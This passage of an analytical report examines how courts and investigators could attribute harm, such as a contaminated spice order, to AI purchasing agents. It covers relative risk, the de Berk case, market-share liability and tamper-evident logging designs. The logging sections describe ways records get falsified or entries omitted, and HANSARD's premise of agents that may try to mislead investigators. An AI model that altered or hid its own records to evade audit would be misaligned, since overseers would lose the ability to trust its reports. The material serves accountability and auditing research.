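Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 12% of people recover without aspirin and 30% with it. Ann can use these figures to work out how much aspirin would improve her chances, but if she takes it and recovers, she can't use them to determine whether the aspirin was the reason, because she might have recovered anyway.

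Similarly, showing that an agent raised the number of illnesses does not show that it caused a particular patient's illness. Suppose that 100 people in every million fall ill each year where clerks buy the ingredients. Among a million similar people whose food contains ingredients bought by the agent, 130 fall ill. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce 130 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so the agent probably did some harm.

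The relative risk (RR) is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. Here it is 1.3. The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is the excess cases as a share of all cases in the exposed group. Here it is 0.3/1.3, or about 23% (30 of the 130 cases).

A patient's probability of causation is the probability that the patient would not have fallen ill without the agent. If nothing distinguishes the 130 patients from one another, and the agent's choices protected nobody, this probability is also about 23% for each of them. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. All 130 patients could therefore lose their lawsuits even if everybody accepted that the agent had made 30 of them ill.

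The opposite happens when the relative risk is slightly above 2. At 2.1, there would be 210 cases, of which 110 would be excess, and each patient's probability would be 52%. All 210 could win, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

Evidence about individual patients can reduce this unfairness. Suppose that 31 of the 130 patients have a strain of bacteria that normally causes one case a year in a population of this size. The relative risk for that strain is 31, so the probability of causation for each of these patients is about 97%. Officials would expect the other 99 cases even without the agent. Injuries from badly maintained equipment have no strain to compare, so the probability for each of those victims might remain 23%.

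### The doubling rule

The attributable fraction passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts use a doubling of risk as a rule of thumb for causation. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists such US rulings. In one of them, *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York said that sufficient epidemiologic evidence requires a relative risk above 2.

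Epidemiologists object that a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely. Dawid and colleagues prove that, if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable, the attributable fraction is only a lower limit on the probability of causation. For a rare illness, the upper limit is 100%. From a relative risk of 1.3, a court can therefore infer that the probability is between 23% and 100%.

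The true figure can be higher because an exposure may harm some people and protect others. Suppose the agent's switch of supplier sickened 80 people who would otherwise have stayed healthy, but spared 50 whom the old supplier's spice would have infected. Cases still rise from 100 to 130, but the switch caused 80 of the 130, or 62%.

Relative risk can also miss injuries that an agent causes to happen earlier. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count something as a cause if the injury would have happened later without it. Suppose an agent delays repairs, and worn parts injure workers in March who would otherwise have suffered the same injuries in November. The number of injuries that year is unchanged, so the relative risk for that year is 1.

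Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, objects that experts equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation so often that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. The objection gives patients little practical help, because they still have to prove their case. If the data allow a probability of causation anywhere from 23% to 100%, patients need other evidence to show that it is above 50%.

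Some judges want other evidence even when the risk has doubled. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, cites a 2011 UK Supreme Court ruling in which Baroness Hale observed that having twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones on the roads doesn't prove that a blue one ran her over. Lord Rodger said that courts should not infer causation from an epidemiological association without non-statistical evidence.

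### Searching among many suspects

If investigators don't know which agent to suspect, they might compare injury rates across all of them. More comparisons produce more false alarms, as they do in disease surveillance.

Suppose one of 10,000 agents is harmful, and a statistical test has a 90% chance of flagging it and a 0.1% chance of flagging any harmless one. On average, the test will flag about 10 harmless agents (9,999 × 0.001) and 0.9 harmful ones. A flagged agent therefore has about an 8% chance (0.9/10.9) of being harmful.

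The 0.1% is the probability that a harmless agent would be flagged. Treating it as the probability that a flagged agent is harmless is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Bayes' rule connects the two by multiplying the odds that the agent is harmful before the test by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is harmful than if it is harmless. For a flag, the ratio is 0.9/0.001 = 900. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 0.09 to 1, which is a probability of about 8%.

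Further evidence raises the odds in the same way. A finding ten times more probable if the agent is harmful than if it is not, such as a supplier's copy of a message in which the agent waived a safety test, would raise the probability to 47%. One that is 100 times more probable would raise it to 90%. If the agent failed the same statistical test on fresh data from another region or year, the probability would reach about 99%. Analysing the original data again would add almost nothing, because any fluke in them would still be there.

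These figures assume that chance is the only source of false alarms. If the agent failed both tests because it buys riskier foods than other agents, the second failure would be weak evidence.

Two medical cases show how much non-statistical evidence matters. In 1988 an American nurse, Jane Bolding, stood trial over deaths in an intensive care unit. Epidemiologists had calculated that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to suffer cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients, and one testified that the odds against this happening by chance were 100 trillion to one. The judge acquitted her because the evidence did little more than place her at the scene. Colleagues of Harold Shipman, an English doctor, noticed a high death rate among his patients, but the first police investigation, in 1998, found too little evidence for charges. Police later found altered wills and falsified medical records,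 and in 2000 a court convicted him of 15 murders.

An agent that places thousands of orders will also often be active where harm occurs. Green and colleagues add that a failed search for supporting evidence where investigators would expect to find it counts in the suspect's favour. This applies less to an operator that has deleted its logs.

### The case of Lucia de Berk

Dutch police arrested Lucia de Berk, a nurse, in December 2001 after a child in her care died suddenly. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison, and on appeal in 2004 she was found guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. The original case relied partly on counts of deaths and resuscitations ("incidents") in three wards, which Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reproduce:

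| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the court consulted as a statistician, calculated that an innocent nurse had a 1 in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents. He assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whoever was working. To adjust for the search among suspects, he multiplied the probability for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward.

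Elffers' biggest mathematical error was to calculate a probability for each ward and multiply the three together. This penalises anyone who has worked in several places. A nurse with an unremarkable probability of 50% in each of ten wards would get a combined figure of 0.1%. When Gill and colleagues pooled the wards but kept his other assumptions, they got a probability of 1 in 3.8 million.

They then dropped the assumption that all nurses have the same rate of incidents. Nurses differ in how readily they call a doctor, for example, and some work more shifts at dangerous times. At the average rate of 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, the expected number in de Berk's 201 shifts is about 3.13. If nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, the probability of at least 14 incidents is (3.13/4.13)^14, or about 1 in 49.

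This figure isn't definitive either, because Gill and colleagues assumed an exponential distribution and didn't measure how much nurses really vary. Under that distribution, one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least double the other's rate two-thirds of the time. Green and colleagues report that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. The recalculations still show clearly that the original figure depended almost entirely on its assumptions.

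The data were also biased. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relied heavily on witnesses who knew she was the suspect, and had no formal definition of an incident. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present. For the children's hospital alone, Gill and colleagues calculate a probability of 1 in 9 million, but it would be 1 in 1,889 if witnesses had forgotten eight incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk didn't work.

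The appeal court said it had not relied on statistical calculations. But it treated one or two of the murders as proved by medical evidence and inferred the rest partly from how improbable De Berk's presence at so many incidents seemed. The toxicological evidence in the case that had started the investigation was later discredited. De Berk left prison in 2008 while the courts reconsidered her conviction, and was acquitted in 2010.

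### Comparing agents fairly

The Royal Statistical Society's report, written in response to cases like this one, advises investigators to consult qualified statisticians, to report effect sizes as well as statistical significance, and to take guidance from experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital. Hospital managers may find it easier to blame one nurse than their own staffing decisions. Similarly, an operator might prefer to blame the developer's model, and the developer to blame the operator's instructions, so neither should choose which explanations investigators consider.

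Investigators should decide what counts as a case before they consider suspects. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. If reviewers call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years, the number of suspicious deaths rises from 10 to 20. If suspicion of the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious before she was hired and 15% afterwards, the number rises from 5 to 30, and she appears to be responsible for a sixfold increase although she caused none of it.

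In a case involving an AI agent, investigators might count every laboratory-confirmed infection from a packaged food within a certain period. They would have to apply this rule equally to food from firms that use the suspected agent, other agents or clerks. If they added doubtful cases only when the suspected agent had bought the ingredients, they would repeat the mistake in the de Berk case.

Reviewers should also work blind. Green and colleagues recommend that toxicologists examine samples without knowing whether the suspect had access to the patient. A lead investigator who knows the whole case can decide what each specialist needs. In an agent investigation, someone could remove the names of the agent, model and operator from each file before asking food safety experts to judge whether a purchase was careless. It would be harder to hide whether a person or an agent made the purchase,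 because an agent's messages may reveal it.

Comparisons between agents also need to account for exposure, meaning how many risky decisions each agent has made. Suppose that one in 1,000 orders for raw ingredients leads to an illness, compared with one in 10,000 orders for packaged goods, whoever places them. Agent A places 9,000 raw orders and 1,000 packaged ones, and agent B does the reverse. We'd expect about 9.1 illnesses from A's orders and 1.9 from B's, so A would look nearly five times as dangerous although both are equally careful. Comparing the two agents' illness rates on raw orders alone would remove the difference.

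Some differences between agents will remain because investigators can't measure everything. For example, an agent whose operator reports every problem will appear in more incident files than one whose operator reports none. Investigators should therefore compare a suspected agent with the spread among similar agents, not only with their average. Gill and colleagues accounted for this spread in their work on nurses.

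Statistics can make up for a missing transcript, but investigators still need to know which purchases the agent made. Suppose an agent triples the risk of illness, but half of the orders that a company attributes to clerks came from the agent. The apparent illness rate for clerks' orders would be twice the true one, so the estimated relative risk would fall from 3 to 1.5. Each patient's estimated probability of causation would drop from 67% to 33%. Under the doubling rule, the company could escape liability because it kept poor records.

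### Paying by market share

A US court has allowed people in one kind of case to claim compensation without showing which company harmed them. Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and by the time the daughters of women who had taken it fell ill, it was usually impossible to find out whose product their mothers had used.

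An older California case offered a partial solution. Two hunters had negligently fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the shot was not his. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, but Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made the pills her mother took.

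In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California let the case proceed under a new rule. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a "substantial share" of the drug DES that her mother might have taken, each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already been dismissed after showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

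Over many cases, a company's payments should roughly match the harm it caused. If 1,000 women suffer equal harm and a company sold 10% of the drug, it probably harmed about 100 of them. Paying 10% of each woman's damages costs it the same as fully compensating those 100. Justice Richardson, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a company would have to pay an individual woman even when it very probably had not caused her injury.

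Suppose 300 sauce makers run identical copies of one AI purchasing agent with the same settings, and every copy switches to the same supplier, whose spice is contaminated. A patient knows that sauce from a canteen made her ill, but the canteen didn't record which firm supplied it. Dividing the damages by each firm's share of the canteen's sauce would be reasonable, as in the DES cases, because the sauces were equally dangerous. It would be just as reasonable if 300 clerks had chosen the supplier, so the similarity to DES doesn't depend on the firms using the same AI model.

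In the DES cases, every company used the same formula, so sales were a good measure of the harm each had caused. The comparison with DES is weaker when operators use the same model differently. One firm might tell its agent to cut costs, and another might require a laboratory certificate for every lot. A firm that bought 30% of the spice but tested all of it would pay far too much under a market-share rule.

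The court also justified its rule by saying that negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost. Sindell alleged that all the makers had failed to test the drug properly or warn of its dangers. An operator that supervised its agent carefully could reply that it was not negligent. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers and operators to argue that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined the harm.

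If the defect is in the model itself, the patient may not need market shares. All the copies come from one developer, which she can name, whereas Sindell couldn't name the maker of her mother's pills. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect made her ill. In the original spice case, she wouldn't need market shares to find the operator either, because the purchase order identifies the food maker.

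Market-share liability also can't solve the problem of the 130 patients. Sindell knew which drug her mother had taken and alleged that it had caused her illness, but she didn't know who had made the drug. When the relative risk is 1.3, most patients may have fallen ill for reasons unrelated to any agent. Dividing the full damages among the operators would charge them for 130 illnesses instead of 30.

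A court could instead award each patient 23% of their losses, so the operators would pay for the equivalent of 30 illnesses in total. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* describes a similar approach, in which experts divide the causation of a worker's disease between the job and other factors. Proportional awards would go well beyond *Sindell*, because they would compensate people whom no agent had harmed. Since 23% is a lower limit on the probability of causation, the operators might still pay too little.

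## What would agents have to record, and who should hold it?

To trace a contaminated sack of spice to the AI agent that bought it, investigators would need a link between the product and the agent's decision. They would also need a full record of the decision, kept for many months, and a way to check that the food maker hadn't rewritten it. Researchers have published detailed proposals for recording what agents decide, but most leave out the link to a physical product. The ways tracebacks fail suggest what that link would have to be.

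### From tracing failures to duties

| Where tracing fails | Missing record | What agents or their operators would have to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies record lots, but not why they chose a supplier | A link from the product to the decision | Store a decision identifier with the lot code, order or work ticket | Inference |
| A factory blends lots without noting which ones | The contents of each batch | Copy every ingredient's decision identifier into the batch record | Inference |
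| An order doesn't show whether a person or an agent placed it | Who or what decided, and on whose authority | Record the agent, its version and the person who authorised it | Published proposal |
| The agent's software doesn't save the exact text the model received | The model's full input | Save the input, the settings and the tool results | Published proposal |
| Each firm logs only its own agents | A link between the firms' logs | Cite the matching entry in the other agent's log | Published proposal |
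| The log comes from the system under suspicion | An independent account | Have a second party record the same actions | Published proposal |
| Firms delete logs before anyone falls ill | The contents of old decisions | Keep them longer for risky tasks | Published proposal |
| The product can cause harm long after the order | The same contents, a year or more later | Match the storage period to the life of the product | Inference |
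| Nobody knows how many harmless decisions look just like the harmful one | A count of all similar decisions | Record every purchase, schedule and repair in one format | Inference |
| A re-run can't show what the old supplier would have delivered | Evidence about the alternative | Keep the rejected offers and samples of the old supplier's goods | Inference |

These record-keeping proposals are inferred from evidence about tracing food and comparing illness rates, not from trials with agents. Someone should test them on a small scale before a regulator makes them compulsory.

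### A decision identifier on the sack

The most important requirement is the decision identifier, because without it investigators may be unable to link a traceback to a transcript. When the purchasing agent chose a supplier, the software around it would generate a random code and write it into the transcript. The purchase order would carry the same code. When the sacks arrived, the warehouse would store the code next to the spice's lot code, and when the factory made a curry, the batch record would list the codes for every ingredient.

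An investigator could then trace a packet of curry from its batch number to the spice lot, and from the lot to the point in the transcript where the agent chose the supplier. If an agent scheduled a repair, the code would go on the work ticket.

An order number could serve part of this purpose, since it should appear in both the transcript and the supplier's invoice. But some important decisions have no order number. The second firm's agent accepted the supplier's papers without buying anything, and an agent that postpones a repair may not order anything either. One decision to switch suppliers can also lead to a dozen orders, and the reasons for the switch will probably be in the transcript of the first order.

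Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends a similar code for digital actions, a "correlation identifier" that lets an auditor match an entry in an agent's log with someone else's record of the same action. Zhao's main example is an agent that sends emails, where software can copy the code every time. But spice passes through warehouses and mixing machines, where people may have to copy the code by hand.

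Judging by the gaps in food companies' existing records, warehouse staff would often fail to type in another number if asked. A barcode on the order and the sack would be more reliable.

### What the transcript should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model and system, settings that affect randomness, and a description of each tool. The company would keep the rest:

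- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it
- a log of changes to the model and that software
- what each tool returned, including errors
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it
- how the agent got access to the tool

The items on the list all concern the agent, its software or its tools, not a lot or a delivery. The field hasn't settled on a list either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats what information incident reports need as an open question.

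One missing field can keep an inquiry from reaching an answer. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. Zhao found such a gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum might show that the agent placed an order, but not with whom.

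*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a working prototype that stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which code it was running, and which agent had asked for the action. Named fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry.

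The prototype deliberately omits the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep it. Keeping it seems the better choice, as long as nobody assumes it is accurate. Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the 2026 intrusions after testing what its models had written, and it could run those tests only because it had the text.

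Hu and colleagues ask for more work before an agent starts. In their case for explicit provenance, from May 2026, records must let investigators measure each party's contribution, trace it through the agent's actions, and intervene before the harm is irreversible. Operators would have to meet five conditions before deployment:

1. They have documented how every component depends on the others.
2. They have tested every combination of components that could run together.
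3. Every party has written down its obligations and when it may intervene.
4. People have rehearsed the response to an incident.
5. Users have shown that the consent process works.

The second condition looks unworkable as written, because an agent with 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations of tools, though only 190 possible pairs. The third condition would take little effort to meet and would be useful, because it would settle in advance whether the second firm's agent had a duty to contact the laboratory named on a certificate.

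Hu and colleagues also tested software monitors that read a run in progress and estimate the risk of failure. On four benchmarks, their trained monitors did much better than chance. This suggests that good records could help stop some failures early, though a spice order that goes through normally might not look like a failure.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. Most such logs use hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

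hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1)),

where H is the function that computes the code. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 41.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain caught edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 fixed this. But an operator could still keep two complete versions of the log, each with a valid chain, and show investigators the one that suited it better. The prototype detected this only when it had already deposited hashes on a public blockchain, outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that a log kept within the operator's systems still requires people to trust the operator.

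A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

Records can omit events without anyone intending it. When a model sent several tool calls in one message, the unmodified harness of SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. Rejected messages were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log.

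Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log to compare it with. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, one AI reader detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. Panels of three people detected 37% of the changes.

The second log recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and what the agent did on the computer. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing this log with the agent's own record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The test used coding tasks, and honest researchers ran the second log, so it shows that an independent record can expose alterations but doesn't show how easy such a record is to get.

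Dai and colleagues found that none of 16 popular agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Zhao proves that a second writer is necessary. Suppose the food maker claims that its agent asked every new supplier for test results, and the agent's log shows purchases from two new suppliers, both of whom it asked. The log would be identical if the agent had also bought from a third without asking and left that purchase out, so it can't confirm the claim. Signatures and hashes don't help, because the missing purchase has no entry to sign or hash. One proven exception would refute the claim, but confirming it requires an independent record of every purchase.

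Agents that buy physical goods are easier to check than agents that write code, because other companies record the same transactions for their own commercial reasons. The supplier keeps the order, the haulier keeps the delivery note and the bank keeps the payment record. Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log with such records in both directions. If the food maker did this every month, an invoice without a matching decision identifier would reveal a purchase missing from the agent's log.

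None of these firms sees how the agent made its choice, but the company hosting the model sees much more. In tests by Dai and colleagues, one model provider's stored copies matched the second log exactly. For the spice order, it would therefore probably be best for the food maker to keep the full transcript, the model's host to keep its own copy of each call, and the supplier to keep the order with its decision identifier.

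A firm that runs its own model has no host to keep a copy. It can offer the best replays, because it can save the exact model and its settings, but its account of what the model received is the hardest to check. As one remedy, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software on protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They haven't built this, and they note that someone could still compromise the hardware's keys. Without such hardware, investigators would have to rely on the supplier and the bank for independent evidence.

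### How HANSARD would work

In August 2026, Sardianos and colleagues proposed HANSARD, a design for recording what AI agents do when those agents may be trying to mislead a later investigation. They assume that some of the people or systems keeping the logs may be dishonest too. They call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system" and have not built or tested it.

**Before the agent starts,** the operator signs and publishes a statement of what investigators will be able to learn from its records. This "readiness profile" lists the channels the system will record and any the operator knows it won't. It also states what the operator will save for replays, how long it will keep records, and what will trigger an alarm. If the food maker later had no record of its agent's memory, investigators could check whether it had promised one, and so tell a record that never existed from one that had disappeared.

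**While the agent runs,** separate recorders capture its activity at five points:

| Recording point | What it would capture in the spice case |
|---|---|
| Model call | The supplier listings and instructions that the model received |
| Tool call | The search of the directory and the order itself |
| Message between agents | The request to check the supplier's papers, and the reply |
| Memory write | A note that the company prefers the lowest bid |
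| Delegation | The handover of the delivery to the scheduling agent |

The recorders are not agents, so text in a document can't make them skip an entry. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each recorder numbers its entries separately for each channel and links them in a hash chain. If entry 43 arrives after entry 41 and there is no entry 42, the system can raise an alarm immediately. The recorders continuously publish summary hashes to a public log that accepts additions but not changes.

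A dishonest recorder could leave out an event and number the remaining entries without a gap. HANSARD can't prevent this within one organisation. It depends on another organisation's records to contradict the false ones. For example, if the food maker's recorder dropped a message between its agent and the second firm's, the second firm's log would still show the message.

The system uses these entries to build a map of what influenced what. It labels each piece of text with its source, so investigators could see that a claim about the spice's safety came from the supplier's own website. The map includes the agent's stated reasons but never counts them as causes. The system can also pause an action until a person signs it, for example when several interchangeable agents are about to act in a way that would leave none of them individually decisive. Ordinary spare agents would also trigger this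 pause, so Sardianos and colleagues expect many false positives until someone calibrates the system.

**After an incident,** investigators freeze the map and use the saved inputs and settings to re-run the agents' decisions.

HANSARD's numbering doesn't reveal actions that never pass a recording point. An agent might send instructions through an unrecorded messaging app, or a manager might phone the supplier. In the simulations by Du and Chen, such gaps hid some of the responsibility but never led their method to assign too much to an agent. This error is tolerable only if investigators report the gap. Listing unrecorded channels in advance would help them do so, but the list would omit any channel that the operator didn't know about or chose to hide.

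### What each grade of evidence allows

HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have. It has four tiers of evidence, and which tiers investigators can reach depends on the operator's preparations, graded L0 to L2.

| Tier | Evidence | What investigators may claim | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from a log | A hypothesis only | L0: no protected recording |
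| E1 | A protected record from one recorder, with proof that nothing on its channels is altered or missing | What the record shows, and what to repair | L1: a list of recorded channels, saved replay settings and declared thresholds |
| E2 | E1 plus re-runs, with the uncertainty stated | That something caused the harm | L1 |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from separate organisations | That a named person or company was behind it | L2: L1 plus standing agreements to share evidence |

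Nobody can raise the level after the event. If the food maker had prepared nothing, even an accurate transcript would support only a hypothesis.

That seems too strict. If an unprotected transcript shows an order for 40 sacks and the supplier independently provides a record of the same order, investigators have good evidence that the agent bought the spice. The strictness makes more sense for the higher tiers. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real investigations to reach only E1, and they warn that using such evidence to accuse a named party can lead investigators to confidently blame the wrong one.

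The tiers also work poorly for closed models. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, investigators could be limited to E1, no matter how carefully the operator prepared.

### Storage and delay

Recording itself took little time and storage in tests. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated workloads, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that another tool recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Recording each event took 93 times as long as adding an entry to an unprotected list, but a single model call usually takes hundreds or thousands of times longer than recording an event.

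Checking an action against rules before allowing it adds a delay. *Auditable Agents* measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for the check and a tamper-evident record together, so a purchase with 100 steps would take less than a second longer.

Saving the full text that a model receives takes far more space than saving the hashes. If the purchasing agent calls its model 1,000 times a day with 200 kilobytes of text each time, the inputs total 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an inexpensive drive. Successive inputs repeat most of their text, so the software could save only the changes.

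HANSARD could cost much more than these tools because it would record at five points, analyse the entries as they arrived and re-run decisions many times after an incident. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether this would be feasible in a busy system. Hu and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of keeping records does. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a small food maker decide how much to spend. Storing decision identifiers and complete transcripts would be a sensible start, since neither requires the rest of HANSARD.

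### Keeping proofs for years and contents for less

Storing transcripts costs little, but old ones can expose private messages, passwords and prices. HANSARD therefore separates proofs from contents, so a company would keep the hashes for years but could delete the underlying text sooner. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that erases the encrypted contents after the storage period but keeps a row for each decision, and the hash chain can still be verified.

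For a slow outbreak, this solves only half the problem. A hash can prove that a transcript is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the transcript from it. Suppose the spice arrives a month after the order, the factory uses it within three months, customers keep the frozen curry for up to a year, and officials need four more months to connect the illnesses and trace them. Investigators may then ask for the transcript 20 months after the order. If the food maker had deleted the contents after six months, it could prove that the agent had made a decision but not what the decision was based on.

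The storage period should therefore depend on what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period for most logs and longer storage for activities where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as online purchases. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. A host that keeps nothing can't serve as the second writer, so a company that opts out for food purchases should have to arrange another one.

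Records of a company's spice orders raise fewer privacy concerns than records from a personal assistant that reads someone's messages, but one agent may do both jobs and store everything in the same transcript. If the agent made purchases in separate sessions, the company could keep the purchase records for two years and delete the private conversations after a month.

An operator can also show investigators selected events without exposing the rest. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype, every event has its own encryption key. If an auditor needs three events out of 1,000, the operator can release three keys that won't open the other 997. The operator can prove that an event belongs to a sealed batch of 1,000 by supplying only about ten more hashes. Separate keys protect privacy only if the operator controls their release. A court that ordered the operator to hand over the key for a whole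 batch could open everything in it.

The same technique weakens the objection that logs reveal trade secrets. Under HANSARD, each company would publish only hashes, so the second firm could prove that one entry about the spice supplier was genuine without showing its other clients' records or how its model works. The entry might still contain confidential instructions, so a court would have to decide who could read it.

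Companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that using one would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, at assumed prices, but they acknowledge that a shared log or a timestamping service may be simpler when the parties have agreed on one in advance. A food maker and its suppliers could name such a service in the contracts they already sign.

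### The spice inquiry, run twice

Suppose investigators with the power to demand records reach the food maker five months after the order. The food maker and the second firm both run agents on OpenClaw with hosted models, and neither has made special arrangements.

Health officials have traced the illnesses to the cheap supplier's spice. The warehouse recorded six deliveries from that supplier but no lot codes, so nobody can tell which delivery was contaminated. The investigators search the agent's transcripts for the supplier's name and find the first order. They can read the manager's instruction to cut costs, the listings that the agent retrieved and a summary of the model's reasoning. The exact text that the model received is gone. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw never saves it, and the host deleted its copy after 30 days. The supplier's files confirm the order, but only the food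 maker's log shows why the agent placed it.

The transcript also shows that the second firm's agent accepted the supplier's papers. The second firm has since wiped the computer its agent ran on, so the inquiry ends at the document check. Investigators know who the buyer was and have a plausible motive, but they cannot find out what the checking agent saw.

Suppose both firms had kept the proposed records. The curry's batch record lists the spice lot and its decision identifier, which leads to the order that bought the contaminated sacks and to the earlier decision to switch suppliers. Published hashes show that nobody has altered the transcript since. The food maker's entry for the document check cites an entry in the second firm's log, which a court orders that firm to disclose. The disclosed entry shows that the agent accepted a laboratory certificate without contacting the laboratory.

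Investigators re-run both decisions from the saved inputs. They find that the purchasing agent would usually have kept the old supplier if it had not been told to cut costs, and that the checking agent accepts the same certificate nearly every time. With matching records from two organisations, HANSARD's rules might allow E3 claims about why the agents acted as they did.

This inquiry ends at the old supplier's warehouse. The investigators still can't say that the switch caused the outbreak without evidence that the old supplier's spice was clean. A court would also have to decide whether the second firm should have contacted the laboratory.

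### Records that nobody opens

Both versions of the inquiry start after officials have connected the illnesses, and better agent logs do little to help them make that connection. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that investigators trace 24% of outbreaks to the batch. If a usable transcript exists for 30% of those, they reach the agent's decision in about 7% of all outbreaks. Having a usable transcript every time would raise that share to only 24%. Tracing half of all outbreaks to the batch, with usable transcripts still available 30% of the time, would raise it to about 15%. Doing both would raise it to about 50%.

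Even then, some harms would go undetected. Hu and colleagues concede that examining one interaction at a time can't detect harm that builds up without any single event crossing a threshold. They call for monitoring whole populations instead, but leave the method to future research.

Decision identifiers might help officials notice links between harms if they could look up a few facts about each decision without opening the transcript. If the lots behind three apparently unrelated outbreaks all traced to purchases by agents that had started using the same model version that month, officials would have a reason to compare the outbreaks. To judge whether this was a coincidence, they would also need the same facts about harmless purchases.

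## What does the law require, and who can investigate?

Keeping the records proposed for purchasing agents is still almost entirely voluntary. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's recent AI laws would require the food maker to keep its agent's transcript. Several public bodies could each demand part of the evidence about an outbreak, but none has a clear mandate to trace the outbreak from the patients back to an agent's decision.

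### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on logs, so suppose the food maker is European. The Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A deployer, roughly an operator, is a company that uses an AI system. A provider develops the system and puts it on the market, but may not have developed the underlying model.

| Article | Duty | Limit |
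|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification |
| 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep the logs for at least six months | Covers only logs under their control |
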